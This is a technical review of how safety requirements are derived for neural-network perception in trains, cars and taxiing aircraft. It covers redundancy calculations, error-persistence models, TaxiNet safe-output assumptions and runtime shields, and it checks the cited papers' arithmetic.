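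The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other can use conventional image processing. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train continues only if all three modules report a clear track. The detector therefore misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

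Published tests suggest that a single channel misses at least 2% of obstacles, and the worked example assumes 4%. If the channels err independently, one module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles, and all three miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The hazard rate is then

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

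which is about 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would not be enough. The paper gives its hazard rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but (2/24) × 0.0016 is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both figures are far above the limit, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

This result assumes that no kind of obstacle is hard for all the channels to detect. Suppose instead that one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that all six miss, such as a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast. The hazard rate is then at least (2/24) × 0.001, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than 800 times the limit, however well the channels detect everything else. The system can stay within the limit only if all six miss fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. The paper doesn't calculate this case.

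Gleirscher and colleagues accept that the channels can share a cause of error, because fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil every camera image at the same time. They expect at least one channel to detect this, since fog produces a series of identical, shapeless images and a sandstorm resembles random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. Milder weather that makes obstacles faint without hiding the whole scene would be harder to detect this way.

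The paper proposes a statistical test for errors in the image processing itself. Software identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-square test checks whether the two channels' pixels are related. If the test finds a relationship, engineers retrain or redesign the network. The paper reports no results from this procedure.

This test probably does not measure the right thing. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a pair whose errors are unrelated. It could also pass two detectors that rely on different parts of a lorry but both miss it in poor light. Counting the obstacles that all six channels miss would be more direct, but by the rule of three, showing that such misses are rare enough would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

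The team also proposes a way to find types of obstacle that a network has never learned. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a set. Engineers sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes according to how the network processes them. They then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database until every class has come up. They use the number of draws to calculate how many more they would need to be nearly certain of finding a further class that the network doesn't recognise, if one exists. They make those draws, and if no such class turns up, they treat the classes as complete. The test can find only obstacles that are in the database, so the database must contain rare objects about as often as real tracks do.

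Redundancy increases false alarms, because one mistaken channel out of six is enough to stop the train. The analysis sets a target for misses but not for false alarms.

The railway standard EN 50129 does not accept the multiplication for this purpose, because it lets designers take credit for redundancy against random hardware faults but not against errors that a network has learned. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which contains no hazard rates of its own.

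Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They conclude that driverless freight and metro trains could be certified on open tracks now, but that high-speed passenger trains could not, because existing detectors are reliable enough only up to 120 km/h. The work is part of a project led by Airbus, but they chose trains because they lacked specifications and data for aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically. They expect to transfer the method to aircraft later.

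### What Siemens could not demonstrate

Engineers at Siemens reached a more cautious conclusion about a driverless regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a project funded by the German government that built an example safety case for an obstacle detector. The project listed 22 properties of machine learning that could make the train unsafe, such as inaccurate labels, a poorly defined operational design domain and a lack of robustness. For each, the team looked for a test, a measurement or documentation showing that the problem was under control.

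Suitable methods existed for most of the list, but the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the problems:

- Simulated images differ from real ones. Methods for measuring the gap exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows it to be harmless.
- The detector may be unreliable in corner cases, meaning rare or extreme situations. Engineers would first need a way to identify these, and then a monitor that reliably recognises unfamiliar scenes during operation.
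- The detector's uncertainty needs to be reduced during development and monitored on the train. The project did not work on this.
- Conditions on the line may drift away from the training data. Monitoring methods exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

They dismissed a related concern, that the obstacles themselves might change, since people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train.

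The gap in corner cases matters particularly for the Bremen calculation. Several networks are more likely to miss the same object if it is unusual and absent from all their training data, and the hazard rate depends on how often that happens. Conventional image processing in half of the channels may help because it does not learn from those data, but how much it helps has to be measured.

Zeller and Schnitzer also struggled to set numerical thresholds. For some of the 22 problems, nobody could clearly determine the effect on the whole train's safety, so they recommend that a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists decide. Pai's derivation replaces this kind of judgement for one quantity, the miss rate per image, in a system with a simple decision rule.

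### European aviation rules at the end of 2026

European aviation rules do not yet include a method for deriving a requirement on a network from a safety objective. Pai notes that the 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not specify how to do this, which measures to use or what values are acceptable.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. The proposal responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15 on accuracy, and EASA intends it as a framework that could later cover all areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A warning that leaves the decision to the pilots would be covered. The public could comment until March 2026,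 and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

A further proposal is supposed to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it would follow in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. Meanwhile, in June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week comment period on a draft extension of its technical guidance. The draft covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for an international aviation conference, EASA argues that the effort put into assurance should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. By that principle, a system that brakes the aircraft automatically would need stronger evidence than one that only warns the crew.

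Industry is writing a more detailed standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee to write it. The document has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. A full draft was open for comment in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from that August, gives June 2026 as the target for publication.

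The committee missed that date. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the European working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish a companion document on use cases in June 2027. It has already drawn on parts of Pai's method in its work.

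## Lane markings and errors that last

NHTSA describes a lane-centring system as one that steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. An error on one image does little harm, because the car moves only a short distance before the next image arrives, but errors that last a second or two can take the car out of its lane. Engineers therefore need to limit how long errors last. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive such limits for a neural network that finds lane markings on a US highway.

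Earlier the same year, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) had found, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that AMLAS, the University of York's own guidance, requires developers to set requirements for a trained component but doesn't explain in detail how to structure them or trace them back to the vehicle. The case study is an attempt to do both.

### From 100 million hours to 94 frames

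The example car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The network reports the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
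| Perception | At most 143 frames in a row with a lateral error above 0.66 m; permitted failure probability 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | The tracker shall not extrapolate the markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

A centred car has 0.95 metres of free lane on each side. If the tracker's estimate is wrong by 0.66 metres and the controller follows it exactly, 0.29 metres remain on one side. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they calculated the 0.66 metres from the safe drivable area, but they do not show the calculation.

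The second perception requirement covers gaps, when the network detects no markings and the tracker extends the most recent ones. The limits of 0.94 seconds and 94 frames match if the camera takes 100 images per second. At that rate, 94 frames correspond to 29 metres of road and 143 frames to 44 metres.

Every frame without a detection counts towards the limit of 94, including frames in which the road has no markings. This makes sense for the tracker, which has nothing to follow in either case. But even a perfect detector would fail the requirement on any 29 metres of road without markings. A supplier could accept this requirement only if the operational design domain excluded such roads.

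A limit written in frames also needs a frame rate. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that followed a non-existent object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a moving car. The error lasted only 39 frames, so it would have been within a limit of 143 frames.

### The eight slots of a requirement

Shahbeigi and colleagues first try a standard template for software requirements. The resulting requirement is that, when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send the positions it has detected to the tracker. A detector that sent the wrong positions would still comply, so they replace the template with one that has eight slots, shown here filled in with the lateral error requirement.

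| Slot | What it contains | Lateral error requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain in which the requirement applies | All of it |
| Condition | A situation that triggers the requirement | None stated |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the network's output | Lateral error |
| Relation | How the metric must compare with the limit | Shall not exceed |
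| Acceptance criterion | The limit | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of frames over which the requirement applies | More than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Confidence | How often the requirement must hold, such as always or at least 90% of the time | Left for later work |

Without the input number, the requirement would forbid even a single frame with a larger error. The confidence slot is the least clear because the paper describes it as two different quantities, a share of the time and the uncertainty about the whole requirement, including its failure probability. Neither is the confidence score that a classifier attaches to an answer.

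The template extends that of FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured sentences into logical formulas. Shahbeigi and colleagues wanted to add probabilities, which FRET lacked at the time. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) has since added them to FRET and tried the result on an aircraft perception system. One requirement there is that a detector must report a runway incursion within 10 time units with a probability above 99.99%. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes the current version, whose fields include scope, condition, probability and timing, but still not confidence.

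### Missing four frames out of five

Suppose that the network reports nothing in a share p of frames, and that each frame is independent of the one before. The probability that 94 given frames in a row contain no detection is then p⁹⁴. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit p to 0.798. They don't show how they got this figure, but

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

and 6 in 10 billion is the failure probability they use elsewhere in the derivation. With independent frames, a detector could therefore miss the markings in four frames out of five and still almost never miss them 94 times in a row.

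This calculation covers a single stretch of 94 frames, but the limits for the vehicle and its perception are per hour. An hour contains 360,000 frames, so a detector with p = 0.798 would produce such a run about once in 22,000 hours. To reduce the rate to 6 in 10 billion per hour, p would have to fall to about 0.71. We can infer very little about how well the detector works in any one frame, even from the corrected limit.

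A limit on very short runs has the opposite effect. Slides by Jama Software (2025) on ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, give the example of a network that never misses a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive images in 100 million hours. If a pedestrian is nearby for one minute in each hour, the camera takes 10 images per second, and misses are independent, the network could miss the pedestrian in only about one image in 245,000. Testing such a requirement directly would take 10,000 cars driving day and night for more than a year.

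### An error that grows by 5% per frame

Treating errors as independent suits random failures, which have no lasting cause. But failures can also persist because consecutive images are alike, as with the runway signs. Shahbeigi and colleagues call these failures semi-systematic. To bound such failures, the researchers assume that errors grow by a factor of 1.05 and require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. They conclude that the network may fail in at most 2.7% of frames.

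The paper doesn't print the formula, but the following one reproduces the result. If the first frame fails with probability p, and this probability rises by 5% at each further frame, the probability that all 143 fail is

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³

This equals 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ when p is 0.027.

A probability can't exceed 1, but 0.027 × 1.05ⁿ passes 1 after about 75 frames and reaches about 28 by the last frame. These impossible values inflate the product, so the formula gives a lower p than the assumption behind it justifies. If the growth stops at 1, the permitted failure rate is about 24%.

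| How errors continue from frame to frame | Permitted failure rate per frame | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 86% | 0.14 |
| Growing by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Growing by 5% per frame without a cap | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| Figure the paper adopts | 11.1% | 0.889 |

The result also depends on the factor of 1.05, for which the paper gives no measurement. With a factor of 1.10 and the same cap, the permitted rate would be about 14%.

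Shahbeigi and colleagues finally choose an accuracy of 0.889, which allows four times as many errors as their own model does. They say they balanced the model's result against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they don't say what these were or how much they contributed. With a failure rate of 11.1%, the uncapped formula gives a "probability" above 10⁷⁸ for 143 failures in a row, while the capped version gives about 10⁻²². An accuracy of 0.889 may therefore be strict enough, but the derivation doesn't establish that.

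They promise the full derivations in a longer paper. That paper does not appear in the University of York's *Research papers*, a list of the group's publications with entries up to May 2026.

### Recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995

Shahbeigi and colleagues set limits on recall and precision by looking for combinations of misses, false detections and correct rejections in which the network reports nothing in at most 79.8% of frames and is wrong in at most 2.7%. These two conditions alone would allow a recall of 0.882 and a precision of 0.866, so the published limits must include a further condition or a margin that the paper doesn't give.

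One of the final limits is also redundant. A detector that meets the limits on recall and precision is wrong in at most 9.4% of cases, so its accuracy is at least 0.906, which already satisfies the separate limit of 0.889. None of the limits enforces the 2.7%, because on a highway where almost every frame contains markings, a detector with a recall of 0.910 misses them in about 9% of frames.

A fourth limit is that the mean squared position error of correct detections must be below 0.66 metres, to match the limit on lateral error. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the lateral limit. The matching figure would be 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres.

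Precision weights all false detections equally, but Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false marking more dangerous if it is closer to the car than the real one. They also don't count anything shorter than 30 centimetres as a marking, so that debris and flakes of old paint are not mistaken for lanes.

A precision of 0.995 allows one false detection in 200, and testers can measure this only if their labels are wrong less often than that. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. Lane markings are probably easier to label than web pages, but people can still disagree about worn paint and road repairs.

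### The same miss rate with longer runs

A Markov chain can describe persistent errors while keeping every probability at or below 1. The simplest version needs only the probability of a miss after a detection and the probability of a miss after another miss. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models a vehicle's perception as a Markov chain and designs controllers that allow for the misses. For a lane detector with a miss rate of 2.7% at 100 frames per second, the simplest version gives the following results.

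| How often a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Runs of 94 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (independent) | 1 frame | Practically never |
| 80% | 5 frames | Once in 530,000 hours |
| 90% | 10 frames | Once in 19 hours |
| 95% | 20 frames | 4 per hour |

Accuracy, recall and precision are the same in every row. A run of 20 frames lasts only a fifth of a second, so the detector in the last row isn't obviously broken. A buyer could set a limit on the first column directly. At this miss rate, keeping long runs to 6 in 10 billion per hour would require that fewer than about 73% of misses be followed by another miss. Testers could estimate that percentage from ordinary video, with far less driving than they would need to observe long runs, but extrapolating from it to long runs is accurate only if the model is.

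How long errors persist depends on their cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that when rain makes a detector misjudge an oncoming car's position, the errors in successive frames can count as independent. When the car's reflective surface causes the error, the error continues because the surface stays the same.

Salay and colleagues use the example of the stopped car from the first section, in which nine misses lose the track and five more lead to a crash. They used physics and simulation to find that, at 40 km/h, the most dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at 10 frames per second. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and they used the binomial formula to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses in those frames.

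They put the chance of a dangerous approach at no more than about 1 in 10,000. Crowded streets account for nearly nine-tenths of this figure, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars there (4.5%) than elsewhere (5.2%). They had only 67 test frames from such streets, so the allowance for sampling error raised the assumed miss rate there to 11%.

Salay and colleagues concede that misses are not independent from frame to frame when a car is unusual, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If only one stopped car in 1,000 were of that kind, the risk would be about ten times their estimate.

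The result is also very sensitive to the miss rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* repeats the analysis with a camera detector that missed up to 23% of cars, even after two kinds of street scene with poor visibility were excluded. At that rate, the binomial formula gives 14 or more misses in about 40% of approaches, compared with 1 in 87,000 at the 6.7% miss rate that Salay and colleagues assumed for uncrowded streets. The later study does not need the formula because it assumes that every missed stopped car leads to a crash.

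Counting misses is a simplification. Salay and colleagues note that two separate groups of nine misses are harmless, even though they add up to 18, because the tracker compensates. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) propose fault trees whose nodes are patterns of errors over time, so that engineers can derive which sequences are dangerous in a given scenario.

### Failures that happen every time

Systematic failures are those triggered by a particular input, a blind spot or a gap in the training data. Shahbeigi and colleagues assign them a probability of 1, because such failures are certain to continue until someone corrects the cause.

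Suppose that the network never finds markings on pale concrete bridges, and that the highway has one such 100-metre bridge every 10 kilometres. Everywhere else the network makes no errors. Its recall and accuracy are 99% and its precision is 100%, so it meets all three limits on the trained model. But the car takes 3.2 seconds to cross each bridge, and the network reports nothing for about 320 frames, so it breaks the 94-frame limit 11 times an hour.

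Requiring a stricter rate would not solve this. With one such bridge every 1,000 kilometres, recall would be 99.99%, and the car would still break the limit about once every nine hours. The network always fails on such a bridge, but the overall rate depends on how often the car crosses one. A test route without such a bridge cannot reveal the problem, however many frames it contains.

For this reason, Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate systematic failures during development. If validation finds a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and developers must repeat the safety process. This rule is sound for known failures, but developers can only eliminate the failures they find. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification that the Jama slides explain, also distinguishes systematic errors from random hardware errors, and it adds a third category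 for AI, insufficient outputs.

### Sunshine first, then rain

Developers can use the robustness requirements to look for blind spots. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into partial operational domains, each a specific set of conditions. Developers first set limits on accuracy, recall, precision and position for one partial domain, such as a highway in sunshine. They then change an attribute, for example by replacing sun with rain, and set limits for the new domain. They continue until the partial domains together cover everything in the full domain that matters to the network.

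AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Here, robustness means that the network meets its performance limits in every partial domain, so good results in sunshine can't mask bad ones in rain. Separate limits would have revealed SMIRK's poor performance on the construction worker. They would also reveal the errors on concrete bridges, if someone had listed road surface as an attribute.

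Developers arrange the attributes in a tree and mark which ones affect the network. Road surface quality does, for example, while air temperature probably doesn't. Leaving out irrelevant attributes reduces the number of tests, and developers record each omission so that reviewers can compare the tests with the full domain.

Shahbeigi and colleagues work out numerical limits only for the first partial domain. Their method of merging the others can also leave combinations of conditions untested. If the first domain is a sunny day, the second a rainy day and the third a dry night, the merged tree contains both rain and night, although no test has combined them. Testing every combination would fix this, but five attributes with four values each give 1,024 domains, and each would need enough images to support its own limits.

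## Taxiway guidance and the sequences of errors it can survive

A limit on consecutive errors, such as the lane detector's 94 frames, treats all errors alike. But in a steering system, whether a wrong answer is dangerous depends on where the vehicle is and what it has just done. Researchers have calculated which sequences of answers are safe for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway.

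TaxiNet takes one camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

### The aircraft without its network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out of the analysis. They divide the taxiway into left, centre and right zones, with the centre zone extending 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. The network can therefore give nine outputs, and the controller turns each into one of three commands: steer left, go straight or steer right.

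1. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every output is correct. If it doesn't, the fault is in the controller.
2. Let the network give any of the nine outputs at every step, however absurd, and find every way in which the aircraft can break a safety limit.
3. Work backwards from each failure to the last output that could have prevented it, and mark the outputs that did not.
4. Delete the marked outputs. The remaining diagram contains every safe sequence of outputs and no unsafe one.

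Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result the weakest assumption, because it forbids nothing that the aircraft could survive. For the model with nine outputs, it comes to this:

| True position and heading | Outputs that keep the aircraft safe |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All nine |
| Centre, heading left | The six that do not make the controller steer left |
| Centre, heading right | The six that do not make it steer right |
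| Left zone, straight | The six that do not make it steer left |
| Right zone, straight | The six that do not make it steer right |
| Left zone, heading left | The three that make it steer right |
| Right zone, heading right | The three that make it steer left |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, but the network classifies it as being in the left zone. The controller steers right, which takes the aircraft into the right zone, heading right. The next output must make the controller steer left. The correct output does this, and so do two wrong ones, "right zone, straight" and "centre, heading right". After any of the other six outputs, the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

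Two errors can therefore be enough for a failure, but a network can also be safe despite misclassifying every image. If it always classified an aircraft on the centreline as "left zone, heading right", the controller would always steer straight, and in the model the aircraft would never leave the line.

### A requirement for single images and a monitor for sequences

Each row of the table is a requirement that testers can check on ordinary labelled images, without video. Each requirement is more lenient than demanding the correct answer, because it accepts harmless errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such statements to help work out requirements for the network.

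The network can be equally accurate in two cases but meet these requirements more often in one than in the other. The paper lists how often the network gives each answer, measured on 11,108 images. The network gets both position and heading right in about 31% of images when the aircraft is in the left zone and heading left, and about as often when it is in the right zone and heading right. But the listed probabilities imply that the output meets the safety requirement 97% of the time in the first case and only 74% in the second. In the first case, most of the errors still make the controller steer back towards the line.

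The diagram can also serve as a monitor during operation, checking the outputs at each step and aborting the taxi as soon as their sequence is no longer in the safe set. The researchers used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to confirm that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit. They also found that the chance of an abort approaches certainty as the taxi gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. With the listed probabilities, the monitor would abort about 15% of runs within three images and nearly half within ten.

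The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position as an input, because the model aircraft carries out every command exactly, so its starting point and past commands determine where it is. The monitor has seven states, one for each row of the table, and in effect calculates the position from those commands. If the model were exact, the aircraft could follow the centreline with the camera switched off. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven braking would move the aircraft away from the calculated position, and the monitor would not detect this. Engineers could include such disturbances in the model, but the method would then forbid more sequences and might find none that is always safe.

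The method scales well to finer divisions. With 101 zones across the taxiway, which give 303 possible outputs, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

### At most m misses in any k steps

Engineers of real-time control systems limit sequences of errors more simply. A control program on a busy processor sometimes finishes a calculation too late, and most controllers can tolerate this occasionally. The engineers therefore require that at most m of any k consecutive steps miss their deadline. They call this a weakly hard constraint, since a hard one would allow no misses. (Some authors use m for the number of steps that must succeed, so a contract should say which is meant.) SMIRK's rule of at most one miss in five images has this form, except that 1% of the five-image windows may break it.

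A toy example shows why the choice of k matters. A cart is 5 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 5 metres per second. Its camera takes five images per second. After each image in which the detector reports the obstacle, the cart brakes and slows by 1 metre per second. After a miss, it keeps its speed. With no misses, it stops in 2.5 metres.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
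| Repeating pattern | 1 miss, 3 detections | 3 misses, 9 detections |
| Miss rate | 25% | 25% |
| At most 3 misses in any 12 images | Yes | Yes |
| At most 1 miss in any 4 images | Yes | No |
| Longest stopping distance | 3.9 m | 5.5 m |

With detector A, the cart always stops at least 1.1 metres short of the obstacle. With detector B, it hits the obstacle at about 2.2 metres per second if the approach begins with the three misses, which happens in one in 12 approaches. Neither the miss rate nor the rule for 12 images distinguishes the two detectors.

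We can derive the same kind of rule for the taxiing aircraft from the table of safe outputs. After one wrong output, three correct ones bring the aircraft back to the centreline, heading straight. It is therefore safe to allow at most one wrong output in any four, but not one in any three, because a second error can arrive just before the aircraft has recovered. No rule that allows two errors in a window is safe, since two in a row can cause a failure. The one-in-four rule is easier to write into a contract than the full diagram, but it forbids many harmless errors.

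TaxiNet falls far short of this rule. Even on the centreline, it gets both position and heading right in only about 65% of images. A much better network would still break the rule eventually. If its errors were independent and affected 1% of images, two errors would fall within four consecutive images about once every 3,400 images, or every six minutes at 10 images per second. For a trained network, a rule of this kind needs either a permitted probability of violation or a monitor that acts when the network violates it.

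### From a confusion matrix to the chance of leaving the taxiway

The weakest assumption separates safe sequences from unsafe ones but does not give their probabilities. The same group calculates these in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities taken from a confusion matrix. This is the matrix for heading:

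| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left (2,101) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right (1,972) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report. When the aircraft is heading straight, the report is "straight" with probability 0.675 (4,748 / 7,035), "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A second matrix does the same for position, using five zones across the taxiway.

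The controller's rules then convert reports into commands. For an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, the two matrices imply that the controller correctly goes straight in 61% of steps and wrongly steers right in 27% and left in 12%. Each command moves the aircraft to a known new position and heading, where other rows of the matrices apply. The whole system is a Markov chain, and PRISM adds up the probabilities of all paths that end off the taxiway.

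The group also tested a run-time check. They used 5,554 separate images to extract rules about the network's internal values that tend to hold when its estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The system discards any image that triggers one of the selected rules and takes another, aborting after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 18% of the 11,108 test images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading.

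The paper presents the resulting probabilities only as curves, but it includes the model, from which they can be recalculated.

| Chance of leaving the taxiway | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Within 9 steps | 7% | 4% |
| Within 29 steps | About 21% | About 14% |

A modest gain in accuracy thus prevents at least a third of the departures. The remaining risk is far too high for an airport, which is unsurprising for an experimental network and a very simple controller.

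The check's drawback is probably greater than the model suggests. The chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million per step if every new image is an independent trial, but consecutive images are usually alike, as with the runway signs, so such a run is probably more likely than that.

The results also depend on how the researchers divide the taxiway. With five zones and no check, about 16% of runs break one of the two safety limits within nine steps. With the three zones of the earlier analysis, the figure is about 45%, although the network and the images are the same. Both models use steps rather than seconds, and a step across a wider zone presumably takes longer. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing designs, not as accident rates.

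### A car that must stop for a pedestrian

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already built a Markov chain from a confusion matrix for a simulated car. The car drives towards a spot on the pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. It must stop just before that spot if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. At every step, the controller treats the classifier's latest label as true. It slows the car for an object, speeds it up for an empty pavement and plans a stop for a pedestrian.

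In their main example, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 images out of 15, as an object in two and as nothing in three. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The label "object" is wrong but also slows the car, so for the first nine steps either label will do, and only the last must be "pedestrian". The chance of stopping is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

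or 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) The more dangerous error is to mistake the pedestrian for an empty pavement, which makes the car accelerate.

Badithela and colleagues then traded precision against recall. With higher precision and lower recall, the car was less likely to stop for the pedestrian. The lower recall caused all of this change, because in their matrices the probabilities for images with a pedestrian depend only on recall. A team that chose its classifier by precision would therefore have picked the more dangerous one. With higher recall and lower precision, the car more often stopped unnecessarily, which broke the other requirement. They conclude that maximising either measure can't satisfy all the requirements on the car.

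### Bright taxiways and dark ones

The TaxiNet calculation assumes that the images in operation come from the same mixture as the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits those images by brightness and reports that TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. It builds a separate confusion matrix for each group and calculates the chance of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps. These probabilities are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

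| Light in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step, whereas a dark taxiway stays dark for the whole taxi. An operator could use the separate results to restrict the system to bright conditions, but would have no reason to do so from the combined figure alone.

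Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for unpredictable changes of light. Suppose that an aircraft starting any stretch, bright or dark, within a given range of conditions fails during that stretch with probability at most ε, and that if it survives, it ends the stretch within the same range. Then the probability of failure over k stretches in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The bound is cautious, and it is useful only if ε is small.

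### Uncertain matrices and aircraft that stop moving

A confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model fitted to such data may be too optimistic, which could let an unsafe system pass verification. Păsăreanu and colleagues had calculated confidence intervals for their results, but the software could handle only the first few steps within two hours.

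*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each probability in the matrix with a confidence interval. It uses the intervals in a shield, a program that checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. The shield tracks where the aircraft might be, based on all the network's outputs so far. It allows a command only if the command is safe with at least a chosen probability, even under the least favourable error rates within the intervals, and the aircraft is stuck if no command qualifies.

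They ran 200 simulations of 20 steps for each version of the shield, setting each to the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All reports, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All reports, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The intervals reduced failures by ten percentage points, but a quarter of the runs still failed. The shield in the first row had the fewest failures because it hardly ever let the aircraft finish. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proposes a shield for a network that outputs a set of possible positions rather than a single one. In a separate comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, on simulated taxiing images, this shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. Shields like these would do well under a requirement that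 limited only failures, so a buyer also needs to limit how often the aircraft may stop without cause.

The mathematical guarantee weakens with each step. If the shield requires a 95% probability of safety at each step, the highest threshold in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of remaining safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

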